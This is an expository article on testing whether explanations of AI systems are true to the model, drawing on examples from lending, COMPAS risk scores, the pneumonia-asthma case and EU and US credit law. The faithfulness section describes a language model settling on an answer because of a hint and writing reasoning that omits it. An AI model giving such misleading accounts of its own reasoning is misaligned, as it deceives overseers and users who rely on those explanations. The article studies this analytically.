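# Are AI explanations true? Checking stated causes and dependencies by predicting unseen cases

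## What it means for an explanation of an AI system to be true

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a particular output, or of how it turns inputs into outputs in general. The field that builds and studies such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a component for explaining itself before the field had that name. Today's systems mostly learn their behaviour from data, so there is no list of rules to consult, yet lenders, doctors and courts use some of them in their decisions. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation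 among the laws that call for some information about the reasoning behind such decisions.

The system whose behaviour someone wants to explain is the target model. A few target models need no separate explanation. Anyone can follow a short decision tree from the top and see which questions led to the answer. A neural network with billions of weights offers nothing comparable, even to someone who holds every one of the weights, so people turn to other kinds of account. The main ones are these:

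- LIME takes one decision, queries the target model on inputs close to the original, and fits a simple model to the answers, whose weights then serve as the explanation.
- Shapley values, which a method called SHAP calculates, share out one output among the input variables by a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.
- A partial dependence plot shows how the target model's average output moves as an analyst sets one variable to each of its values in turn and leaves the other variables as they stand in the data.
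- A language model's account of its own answer is a text, written before or after the answer, that gives reasons for it.
- A description of an internal part assigns a meaning to something inside the network, for instance a pattern of activity that stands for Texas.

LIME and SHAP produce attributions, which are statements, usually numbers, of how much one input contributed to an output. A partial dependence plot shows a variable dependency, which is whether and how the output changes when one variable changes and the others stay fixed.

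### The claims inside an explanation

Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, uses the example of a model that predicts strokes. A patient with a body mass index of 33 is predicted to be at high risk, and the explanation she receives is that the prediction would have been low with an index of 27. This is a claim about a cause, and philosophers have long argued about what makes such claims true. Carl Hempel wanted an explanation to derive the event from laws of nature. Wesley Salmon wanted it to cite factors that make a statistical difference. Critics objected, among other things, that statistical association is not causation, and Freiesleben describes how causal accounts, including James Woodward's, then became prominent. On these accounts, a factor explains an outcome if intervening on the factor would have changed the outcome, and observing that the two occur together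 is not enough.

To apply the interventionist test to an AI system, we change one input variable, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the output changes. Let *f* be the target model, *a* the value the variable had, *b* another value it could have had, and *r* the rest of the input. Then *a* rather than *b* caused the output if *f*(*b*, *r*) differs from *f*(*a*, *r*). The choice of *b* matters because some values, such as a body mass index of 32, might have left the stroke prediction unchanged. Doctors cannot observe how the same patient would have fared at a lower weight, but anyone with access to the target model can run it on a counterfactual input, which is a copy of the original input with something changed.

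Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a lending model refuses everyone with a past default and everyone without a job. For an unemployed applicant with a past default, changing either fact alone doesn't reverse the refusal, but it would be odd to conclude that neither fact contributed to it. The tester has to change both to detect the effect of either.

A claim about dependency adds a direction, and often an amount, to a claim about one cause. "Predicted risk rises with age" is true of the stroke model if *f*(*b*, *r*) is larger than *f*(*a*, *r*) whenever age *b* is greater than age *a*. Such a claim needs to specify whom it covers, because it can be true on average but false for a particular patient. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows an average over many people, which can rise while the output falls for some of them.

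Readers also tend to assume that nothing else mattered, though explanations rarely state this. Martens and colleagues describe a refused loan applicant who is told that approval would have followed from a higher income, ten more years in the job and a much smaller loan. Changing the applicant's gender from female to male would also have led to approval, but the lender chose not to mention this. The explanation may be correct, but it gives the false impression that the list is complete. The claim that nothing else mattered is true only if the output stays the same under every change to the variables the explanation leaves out, including changes to several at once. Checking this takes far more work than checking a single cause.

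An explanation can also name too much. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a language model could pass a common test of its explanations by repeating the whole input word for word, because it would then mention every factor that made a difference. A useful explanation must leave out the factors that made none. It can also leave out detail its audience does not need, as Phillips and colleagues allow. For example, "mainly your income" can be true when other factors also made a small difference, but "only your income" would then be false.

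*Position* (Karimi, 2026) argues that explanations of AI systems have a ground truth, though it is hard to get at. This disputes a frequent complaint in the field that there is no correct explanation to compare with. The truth lies in the system's causal model, which consists of the variables and the equations by which each depends on others. An answer is correct if it matches what that model yields, whether the question is what tends to go with what, what would happen under an intervention, or what would have happened in one particular case. For a neural network that behaves deterministically, the variables are the layers and the outputs, and the particular input fixes the conditions of the run. So there is a fact about whether a variable made a difference to a refusal, even if nobody has worked it out.

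The same standard applies to explanations of a model's internal parts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount an experiment in which researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". At that stage, "this part represents Texas" was a hypothesis. The researchers then suppressed the feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the description had been wrong, the swap would probably have had a different effect or none. Šekrst and Geld warn that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what the state does.

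### A lender that looks only at postcode

A hypothetical lending model uses only the applicant's postcode. It approves applicants from one group of postcodes and refuses those from another. Richer people mostly live in the first group, so income and postcode usually go together. An analyst who does not know how the model works concludes that the decision depends on income, with high earners approved and low earners refused. This explanation is false because the model does not use income.

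Suppose the analyst now tests the income explanation on 100 applicants who were not used to make it. For 90 of them, the income band matches the postcode group. The other ten are high earners in the refused postcodes or low earners in the approved ones. Someone who predicts the model's decisions from income gets 90 right, while someone who predicts them from postcode gets all 100 right. Ninety is a respectable score, and without the postcode predictions for comparison, the analyst might well stop testing. Although the income explanation is false, a broker could still use it quite successfully to decide which clients to send to this lender.

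Intervening on the inputs distinguishes the two explanations. If we switch every applicant's income band and leave the postcode alone, none of the model's decisions change, but the income explanation implies that all 100 should. It now predicts only ten decisions correctly, for the ten people whose new income band matches their postcode. The postcode explanation still predicts all 100. The model is the same in both tests, but the false explanation scored 90 on the real applications because income and postcode were correlated, and switching income alone reversed that correlation.

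A refused applicant who trusts the income explanation, gets a better-paid job and reapplies from the same address will be refused again. A regulator worried about discrimination between neighbourhoods who trusts the same explanation would examine income instead of address.

### True of the model, true of the world, plausible

Suppose low income makes people default, but a credit model relies on a proxy for income instead of income itself. Then "low income leads to default" is true of borrowers, but "the model refused you because of your income" is false of the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and remark that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart.

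The question "What would happen if I earned more?" has two readings. If only the applicant's income changes and the address stays fixed, the lending model's decision stays the same. But a person who earns more may move to a better district, and the new postcode then changes the decision. Freiesleben separates four things that an explanation may be about: associations in the model, the effects of interventions in the model, associations in the world, and the effects of interventions in the world. A method that works for one of these may not work for another.

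*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two ways of calculating Shapley values disagree. The interventional way breaks the links between variables. The observational way keeps them, so a variable can receive credit for the information it carries about related variables. Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not from body mass index. The interventional values correctly gave body mass index no importance, since the model did not use it. The observational values gave it some importance because heavier people have larger waists, and that attribution is false if read as a statement about the model's computation.

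Chen and colleagues then compared interventional and observational Shapley values on loans. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's variables by each kind of value, and reset up to ten of the top-ranked variables to their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. They also took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. Here the observational values recovered more of the 40. They conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. This seems right for a biologist who cares about genes rather than one fitted model. For a refused applicant, the interventional values are the only option, because the decision came from the bank's model.

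Researchers made the same distinction when they first extracted if-then rules from neural networks. They measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the rules and the network agree, separately from accuracy, the share that the rules get right. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* likewise defines accuracy as how well an explanation predicts unseen data and fidelity as how well it approximates the output of the model being explained. If that model is very accurate, the two scores tend to rise together.

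Accuracy and fidelity can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose 95 of the 100 applicants repay or default as their income band would suggest, and the five exceptions are not among the ten whose income and postcode disagree. The income explanation then predicts repayment correctly 95 times. The postcode explanation, which describes the model perfectly, does so only 85 times, exactly as often as the model itself. The false income explanation is therefore more accurate, even though it matches the model's decisions for only 90 applicants and the postcode explanation matches all 100. Choosing the more accurate explanation here would mislead anyone who wants to know about the model.

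NIST uses the words differently. Its principle of "explanation accuracy" requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", or accurately reflects the system's process, or both. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was right, so a bad decision can have a correct explanation. NIST's explanation accuracy is therefore about truth to the model and is close to what others call fidelity, as Phillips and colleagues note. It still requires more than agreement in outputs. The income explanation agrees with the lending model nine times in ten, but this does not mean that it gives nine-tenths of the reason for any decision.

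NIST has a separate principle, "meaningful", for whether the intended recipient understands the explanation. Phillips and colleagues state that an explanation can meet this principle without being correct. A plausible explanation, meaning one that convinces its reader, may also be correct or incorrect. Most people expect a lender to look at income, so the false explanation above is probably easier to believe than the true one. A refusal letter that cites "employment stability" also sounds sensible, but Martens and colleagues use this phrase as their example of an unfaithful explanation, because the model in their example does not use that variable.

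An explanation can be attractive for reasons that have no bearing on its truth. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) follows the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in separating virtues that count towards a theory's truth, such as consistency with the facts, from pragmatic virtues, such as simplicity and elegance, which are reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. People who rate explanations may reward either kind, and we can't tell from a high rating which kind they rewarded.

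### Faithfulness when the explanation is a text

An explanation that is true of the model is usually called faithful. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, quoted by Siegel and colleagues, define an explanation as faithful insofar as it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind ...". For language models, this definition covers two requirements, which Siegel and colleagues name separately.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and it can be faithful even if it was written afterward. In one example, a language model is given the sentence that three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and must judge whether this supports the statement that the horses are scrawny. When the experimenters insert the word "joyous" before "horses", the model's probabilities for its possible verdicts shift by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its new explanation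 is that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation is faithful because it names the word that changed the model's probabilities.

Causal faithfulness adds the condition that the answer must depend on the written reasoning, which is possible only when the model writes the reasoning before the answer. If someone edits the reasoning halfway through and the answer stays the same whatever the edit, then the written steps did not produce the answer, however sensible they look. Dependence alone is not sufficient, because a model could settle on an answer due to a hint in the question, write an argument that omits the hint, and then follow that argument. The answer would depend on the text, but the text would omit the hint that led to the answer.

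*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also argues that a model could pass every behavioural test of this kind even if the process that writes the explanation never uses the actual cause. The model might instead infer what probably influenced it, much as an outsider would. An explanation inferred this way can still be true, as a good guess can. But the next one may not be, because a model that infers its own reasons will tend to get them wrong when its behaviour is unexpected.

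### Why prediction serves as the test

Anyone can inspect a lending model that uses one variable and see whether an explanation of it is true. This is rarely possible with the systems people want explained. Molnar writes that real data come with no ground truth for explanations, and that only simulated data can supply something like it. Karimi counts tracing a network's internal mechanisms as successful causal discovery, but notes that billions of small components are more than a person can take in.

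Direct intervention is the obvious alternative, but it has its own problems. An applicant refused by a bank cannot rerun the bank's model. Changing one variable while holding the rest fixed can create impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's response to these may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Intervening inside a network takes even more work. Šekrst and Geld stress how much human effort an analysis like the Dallas one takes for each prompt.

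A claim about causes has consequences that people can check. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that an explanation of how variables drive a model's output carries an implicit, falsifiable claim that one can use it to make predictions. The predictor may be a person, another AI model or, as in their work, a formula built from the explanation alone. They score the formula on held-out data against both the real outcome and the target model's output. Only the score against the model's output bears on whether the explanation is true of the model. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well a predictor can predict the target model's output when given the explanation.

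In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) adopt philosopher of science Heather Douglas's view that an explanation counts as scientific only if it makes testable predictions available, and they advise against simply accepting the most plausible explanation. They use scurvy as an example. The Royal Navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, on good experimental evidence, but for more than a century afterward the remedy occasionally failed for no apparent reason. The juice had been boiled, stored in copper, or made from West Indian limes. "Citrus juice cures scurvy" and "a compound in fresh lemons cures scurvy" fit the early successes equally well, but they predict different results for boiled juice, so testing it can help distinguish them. In formal terms, Boge and Mosig look for evidence that one explanation makes nearly certain and its rival makes nearly impossible.

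The lending example has the same structure. The two explanations imply the same decision for 90 of the 100 applicants, so all the evidence for choosing between them comes from the other ten. If the sample had contained no such people, both explanations would have scored 100. The altered applications are more informative because the two explanations imply different decisions for 90 of the 100. Even setting aside the formal limits on what prediction can establish, a predictive score means little without some knowledge of which rival explanations the test inputs could have ruled out.

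An explanation of a single output can be refuted if it implies how the model would have responded to a different input. "You were refused because of your income" implies that the same application with a higher income would have had a different result, and one rerun of the model can show that it would not. Zukerman holds that refutability is irrelevant to explanations of a single output because they concern one outcome of one model, so no further instance could refute them. That would be fair if such explanations only recorded what happened. But a few lines later Zukerman grants something close to this implication, counting the ability to handle counterfactual and hypothetical questions among the virtues of an explanation.

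## Case reports from courts, hospitals and lenders

The lender that looks only at postcode is invented. Real disputes over stated causes are messier, usually because the people arguing can't inspect the model or rerun the events. Three are documented well enough to follow in detail: one from the US courts, one from a pneumonia project of the 1990s and one from automated credit checks. Cases like these prove that a false or misleading explanation can get past competent people, and they show the consequences. They can't show how often this happens, because correct explanations and unchallenged wrong ones leave no case to report. These three came to light partly by luck. Florida has strong open-records laws, the pneumonia team happened to train a readable model alongside the unreadable ones, and an Austrian customer was willing to litigate over a phone contract worth ten euros a month.

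### COMPAS and race

COMPAS is a commercial score, sold by Northpointe (now equivant), that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias in its article *Machine Bias*. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones had received a medium or high score. These figures are valid however the score is calculated. But ProPublica also made a claim about what drove the scores, and for this it needed an explanation of COMPAS.

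The reporters could not see the formula, so they fitted one of their own to the scores, a method they describe in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. For 6,172 defendants they ran a logistic regression, which has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance of a medium or high score, each *x* is a fact about the defendant, and each *b* is a weight that the regression chooses to fit the data. The facts were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant went on to reoffend. Being black had a weight of 0.477, about seven times its standard error. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later ones, the fitted chance of a medium or high score comes to about 18%. For a black man who is otherwise the same, it is about 26%. This is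 where ProPublica got its statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score. (That it matches the 45% in the count is a coincidence.)

ProPublica's main article said that this test had "isolated the effect of race". But the same article notes that the COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, so nobody can change a defendant's race in the input and see whether the score changes. If the score depends on race, it does so through other answers, such as whether a parent ever went to jail. The weight on race could also reflect something the regression measured badly.

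Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica measured age badly. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45, so its regression treated a man of 26 and a man of 44 as the same age. If the score falls steadily between those ages, and black defendants within the band are younger on average, they will have higher scores because of their age. In the regression, that difference may appear as an effect of race. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger overall, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants, according to a preprint of the paper (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018).

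To find out how the score varied with age, Rudin and colleagues began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from the questionnaire. Under that formula, people who were first arrested at their current age and have the lowest subscale scores must have the lowest possible score for their age. So the researchers plotted every defendant's raw score against age and looked at the lower edge of the plotted points. The edge would be a straight line if the guide's formula were right, but it was bent. For the general score, it fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Between 25 and 45, a range that ProPublica's regression treated as a single age, the drop is about 0.85 points.

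Rudin and colleagues could use this method even though their data lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse. They only had to assume that, at most ages, some people have the lowest possible subscale scores. They could check this assumption for some subscales but not for others.

They then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict what was left of each score, with and without race as an input. They reasoned that the missing subscales probably correlate with race, so if those subscales mattered much, race should substitute for them and improve the predictions. Adding race only reduced the typical error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 0.533 to 0.524 on the general score. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. They also repeated ProPublica's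 regression and again got a large weight on race, so the reporters had not miscalculated. The reporters' mistake was to infer that COMPAS depends on race because a formula containing race predicts its scores well.

The same caution applies to the reanalysis, because a formula that predicts COMPAS scores almost as well without race does not prove that race plays no part. Adding race slightly reduced the error in all eight comparisons that Rudin and colleagues report. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained after age, so the scores may also depend on answers about jobs and family, which may correlate with race. The researchers say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. ProPublica's causal claim lacks support, but nobody outside the company has established the true explanation.

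ProPublica had by then defended its regression against a 37-page critique from the vendor. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* gives the regression the more modest aim of identifying a possible relationship between race and high scores while controlling for other variables. A claim about association is easier to defend than a claim to have isolated an effect. But ProPublica also maintained that age, sex and criminal history could not explain the racial gap, and three broad age bands are a weak basis for ruling out age.

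Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the vendor, Northpointe, as replying to the reanalysis that the formula in its guide was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. They take this to mean that age may well enter the score in a transformed way. If so, the company published a misleading explanation when only it could have given a correct one. Northpointe also objected that the comparisons "without age" still included age at first arrest. The researchers replied that they had looked for an effect of that variable and found none.

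This secrecy harms defendants, among others. Northpointe says that agencies using COMPAS have full access to its variables and scoring. The person being scored has no such access. The 2018 preprint describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole and then discovered an error on his COMPAS form. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score.

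### Matching the outputs with different variables

ProPublica's regression is a stand-in, a simpler model fitted to the target model's outputs and then read as an explanation of it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes two arguments against explaining models this way.

One argument is that a stand-in must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the target model everywhere, it could replace that model. A stand-in that agrees with the target model 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. This is a fair warning about stand-ins for a whole model, but it doesn't show that every explanation is false. The statement "You would have been approved without the past default" can be true of one decision without describing any others.

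Her other argument applies even when the agreement is nearly perfect. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in could make similar predictions using a rule that gives a defendant's race as the reason for expecting an arrest. Someone who compared only the outputs would find the rule fairly accurate, but it would misdescribe how the target model works and badly mislead a judge or a defendant. The COMPAS case suggests that, in practice, outputs may be weak evidence of how a model works. Rudin and colleagues cite a separate analysis that considered the many models that closely approximate COMPAS and identified those that relied on race the most and the least.

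Rudin suggests calling such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's regression is unobjectionable as a summary of predictions, because black defendants in Broward County did tend to receive higher scores than white defendants in the same age band with the same number of prior offences, whatever formula produced the scores.

Her preferred remedy is to use models that people can read. For predicting arrests, she points to a model that is as accurate as COMPAS but has only three short rules, based on little more than age and past crimes. A defendant can check these rules by hand. The remedy is much harder to apply to a large language model, because nobody has a similarly simple substitute for one.

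### Asthma and pneumonia

Readable models also leave some questions open. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s in which several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

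The team was also testing a system that learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One of the rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Caruana's slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

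Treatment can reverse a pattern like this. Suppose that with ordinary care, 10 in 100 pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 20 in 100 of those with asthma, and that intensive care reduces the 20 to 5. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records will show 5 deaths per 100 with asthma and 10 per 100 without. A model trained on these records correctly predicts the lower figure for asthma. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients with asthma because they appear to be the safest. Without intensive care, their death rate will go back up to 20 in 100 or more.

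"Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was thus a correct explanation of the model, while "asthma lowers the risk" was false of the disease. Caruana and colleagues later trained a new kind of model on 9,847 of the project's patients, and there the correct half is easy to verify. Their model adds up separate terms:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of variables

The model computes a score from its terms, and a fixed function turns that score into a probability of death. Each of the 46 variables has its own term, which anyone can plot. The asthma term is lower for patients who have asthma, so changing that entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the term's contribution to the predicted risk. Because the terms are the model itself, readers don't have to trust a separate approximation of it.

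Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed the danger. Caruana and colleagues kept back 4,352 patients for testing, but hospitals had treated these patients in the same way as the rest, so a model that rated asthma as dangerous would probably have done slightly worse on them. The error lies in using the prediction to judge what would happen to a patient without intensive care. The records offered no direct way to judge that, because the variables do not include whether a patient went to intensive care.

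The project team could have repaired the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but it declined to use them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, and the networks rated pregnancy as safe too. The team chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

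The newer model was as easy to correct and no less accurate, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. Reading its terms turned up other possible cases of the same problem. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care is again the reason. Predicted risk is also lower for patients with no recorded test of blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney trouble, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. An expert can delete or redraw such a term, but if a hospital removed asthma and retrained the model, related entries such as wheezing might reproduce part of the pattern.

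The story has become a standard warning, but the intensive-care account remains an expert judgement about why the pattern arose. The 2015 paper states it as fact, while an abstract of a talk on the same case, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes it as what the doctors thought probable when the team asked them. The account fits what doctors know about asthma and is much more believable than the idea that asthma protects people. A trial that withheld intensive care from some patients with asthma would settle the matter, but it would be unethical.

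### The reasons lenders must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons. The official commentary on the regulation adds that these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a plausible reason is not enough if the model did not use it.

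Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "too much existing debt", each tied to a factor in the model. With a traditional scorecard, the lender awards points for each factor and approves anyone who reaches a pass mark. To explain a refusal, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The commentary accepts either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120 shows that the two comparisons can produce different reasons.

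| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 70 | 45 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 45 | 52 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | 90 | 145 | 122 |

Compared with all applicants, this person is 30 points short on payment record and 15 short on debt, so payment record is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, this person is 5 points short on payment record and 22 short on debt, so debt is the main reason. A lender could list all the factors if there were only three, but real models may use dozens or hundreds. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so the choice of comparison can determine which reasons an applicant is given.

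Neither answer is false, because the lender scored both factors and both fell short of the comparison it chose. But an applicant who receives the letter will probably read the main reason as advice. If she brings her debt into line with those who barely passed, her total rises to 112 and the lender refuses her again. She would reach 120 and get the loan by improving her payment record to the average for all applicants. She can't tell from the phrase "too much existing debt" which comparison the lender used, or whether fixing the problem would be enough.

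A machine-learned model may have no points to compare. Lenders can instead calculate attributions such as Shapley values, which also require a comparison group, plus a decision about how to treat correlated variables. Chen and colleagues found that observational Shapley values assigned some importance to body mass index in a model that did not use it. A lender that chose the reasons in its letters this way could cite a factor its model did not score, which Regulation B does not allow.

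The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addressed such models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender who relies on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to check their accuracy. Circular 2023-03 covers the sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. Lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the list if it is not the real one.

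Neither circular is still in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, and the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), reports that they were among 67 guidance documents the Bureau withdrew that day. Such guidance generally doesn't bind anyone or create rights, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) notes, and withdrawing it does not amend the Act or Regulation B. The Bureau has continued this approach. When it dropped separate guidance on noncitizen borrowers, it concluded that nothing beyond Regulation B was warranted, according to CU Times' *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Noncitizen Borrowers Under ECOA* (2026). A US lender using a neural network in late 2026 must therefore still give true reasons, but it no longer has the circulars' account of what this means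 for a model that nobody can read.

European law has moved the other way, through a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, on the basis of an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case, points out that CK's credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute eventually reached the administrative court in Vienna. In February 2022 that court referred it to the EU's highest court, which ruled three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22.

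The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must allow them to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the judgment. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

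Anyone who can run the scoring model on altered data can check an explanation of that kind, but CK could not. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the ruling does not require companies to publish their algorithms, but that they can't use trade secrecy to withhold the relevant information from a court or data protection authority. The court or authority then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know. An authority that obtains the model could change one entry in CK's file, rerun the credit check and see whether the company's explanation was true.

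## What can be proved about attributions and prediction

People who can't rerun a credit model often have only its past decisions, so they test an explanation by counting how many of those decisions it would have predicted. They can use statistics to calculate exactly how strong this evidence is.

Let *f* be the target model and *g* a predictor built from the explanation. If the test inputs come from some fixed distribution, *f* and *g* agree on inputs from that distribution at some true rate *p*. The tester draws *n* inputs independently and finds agreement on a share *p̂* of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

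P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which is 0.043 for 1,000 inputs. So if an explanation predicts 930 of 1,000 decisions, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate runs from 88.7% to 97.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. The calculation doesn't depend on the model, so the bound applies equally to a scorecard and a network with billions of weights. It does require the tester to choose the explanation before looking at the test inputs. Someone who tries 100 explanations on the same 1,000 inputs and reports the best one needs a margin of 6.4 points, because one of the 100 may have scored well by luck.

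The interval applies only to average agreement over the distribution that the test inputs came from. *f* and *g* could disagree on every input which that distribution never produces, and *p* would still be 100%. In a town where income and postcode never diverge, an explanation that says the lender uses income would get a perfect score even though the lender uses postcode. A test can also miss rare inputs. If one applicant in 10,000 belongs to some group, a test on 1,000 applicants has a 90% chance of including nobody from it.

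### Measuring the faithfulness of single explanations

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, apply the same reasoning to methods that explain one decision at a time. They define two measures:

- Consistency is the probability that the model gives the same output to an input and to another input, drawn at random from those that received the same explanation.
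- Sufficiency is the probability that it gives the same output to an input and to another drawn from all those to which the explanation applies, including inputs that received a different explanation.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and an explanation method says this is because it contains a zebra. Consistency compares only the photographs that the method explained by a zebra, while sufficiency compares all photographs that contain one, including any that the method explained by a baobab tree.

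Both measures depend on the mix of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues split a dataset about people's work and income into two populations with different shares of high earners, and tested four explanation methods on each. Anchors, which explains a decision by a rule covering similar cases, had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). A faithfulness score measured on one bank's customers may therefore not hold for another's.

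To estimate consistency, a tester needs to see the same explanation at least twice. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their estimate is at most

4/*n* + (Σ *p*(π) exp(−(*n* − 1) *q*(π)))²

The sum runs over all explanations π, where *p*(π) is the share of inputs that receive π and *q*(π) is the share that can be used to check it. When measuring consistency, the two shares are equal. With 1,000 inputs and 20 equally common explanations, the second term is close to zero and the typical error is at most about 0.06. Increasing the number of equally common explanations to 10,000 raises the bound to 0.82, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1.

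If every input gets its own explanation, no sample is large enough to estimate the explanations' consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that, with probability 1, give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other only 0.5. They also met the problem in practice when they "explained" film-review classifications by highlighting every word. The true scores were 1 by definition, but the estimates were zero because no two reviews in the test were the same. Language models also seldom word their free-text explanations alike, so a tester would first have to decide which ones count as the same.

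SHAP has perfect consistency by construction. Its values for an input add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same values must have the same output. Someone could therefore recover the output from the explanation, but the explanation may still credit the wrong variables.

### How a variable the model ignores gets half the credit

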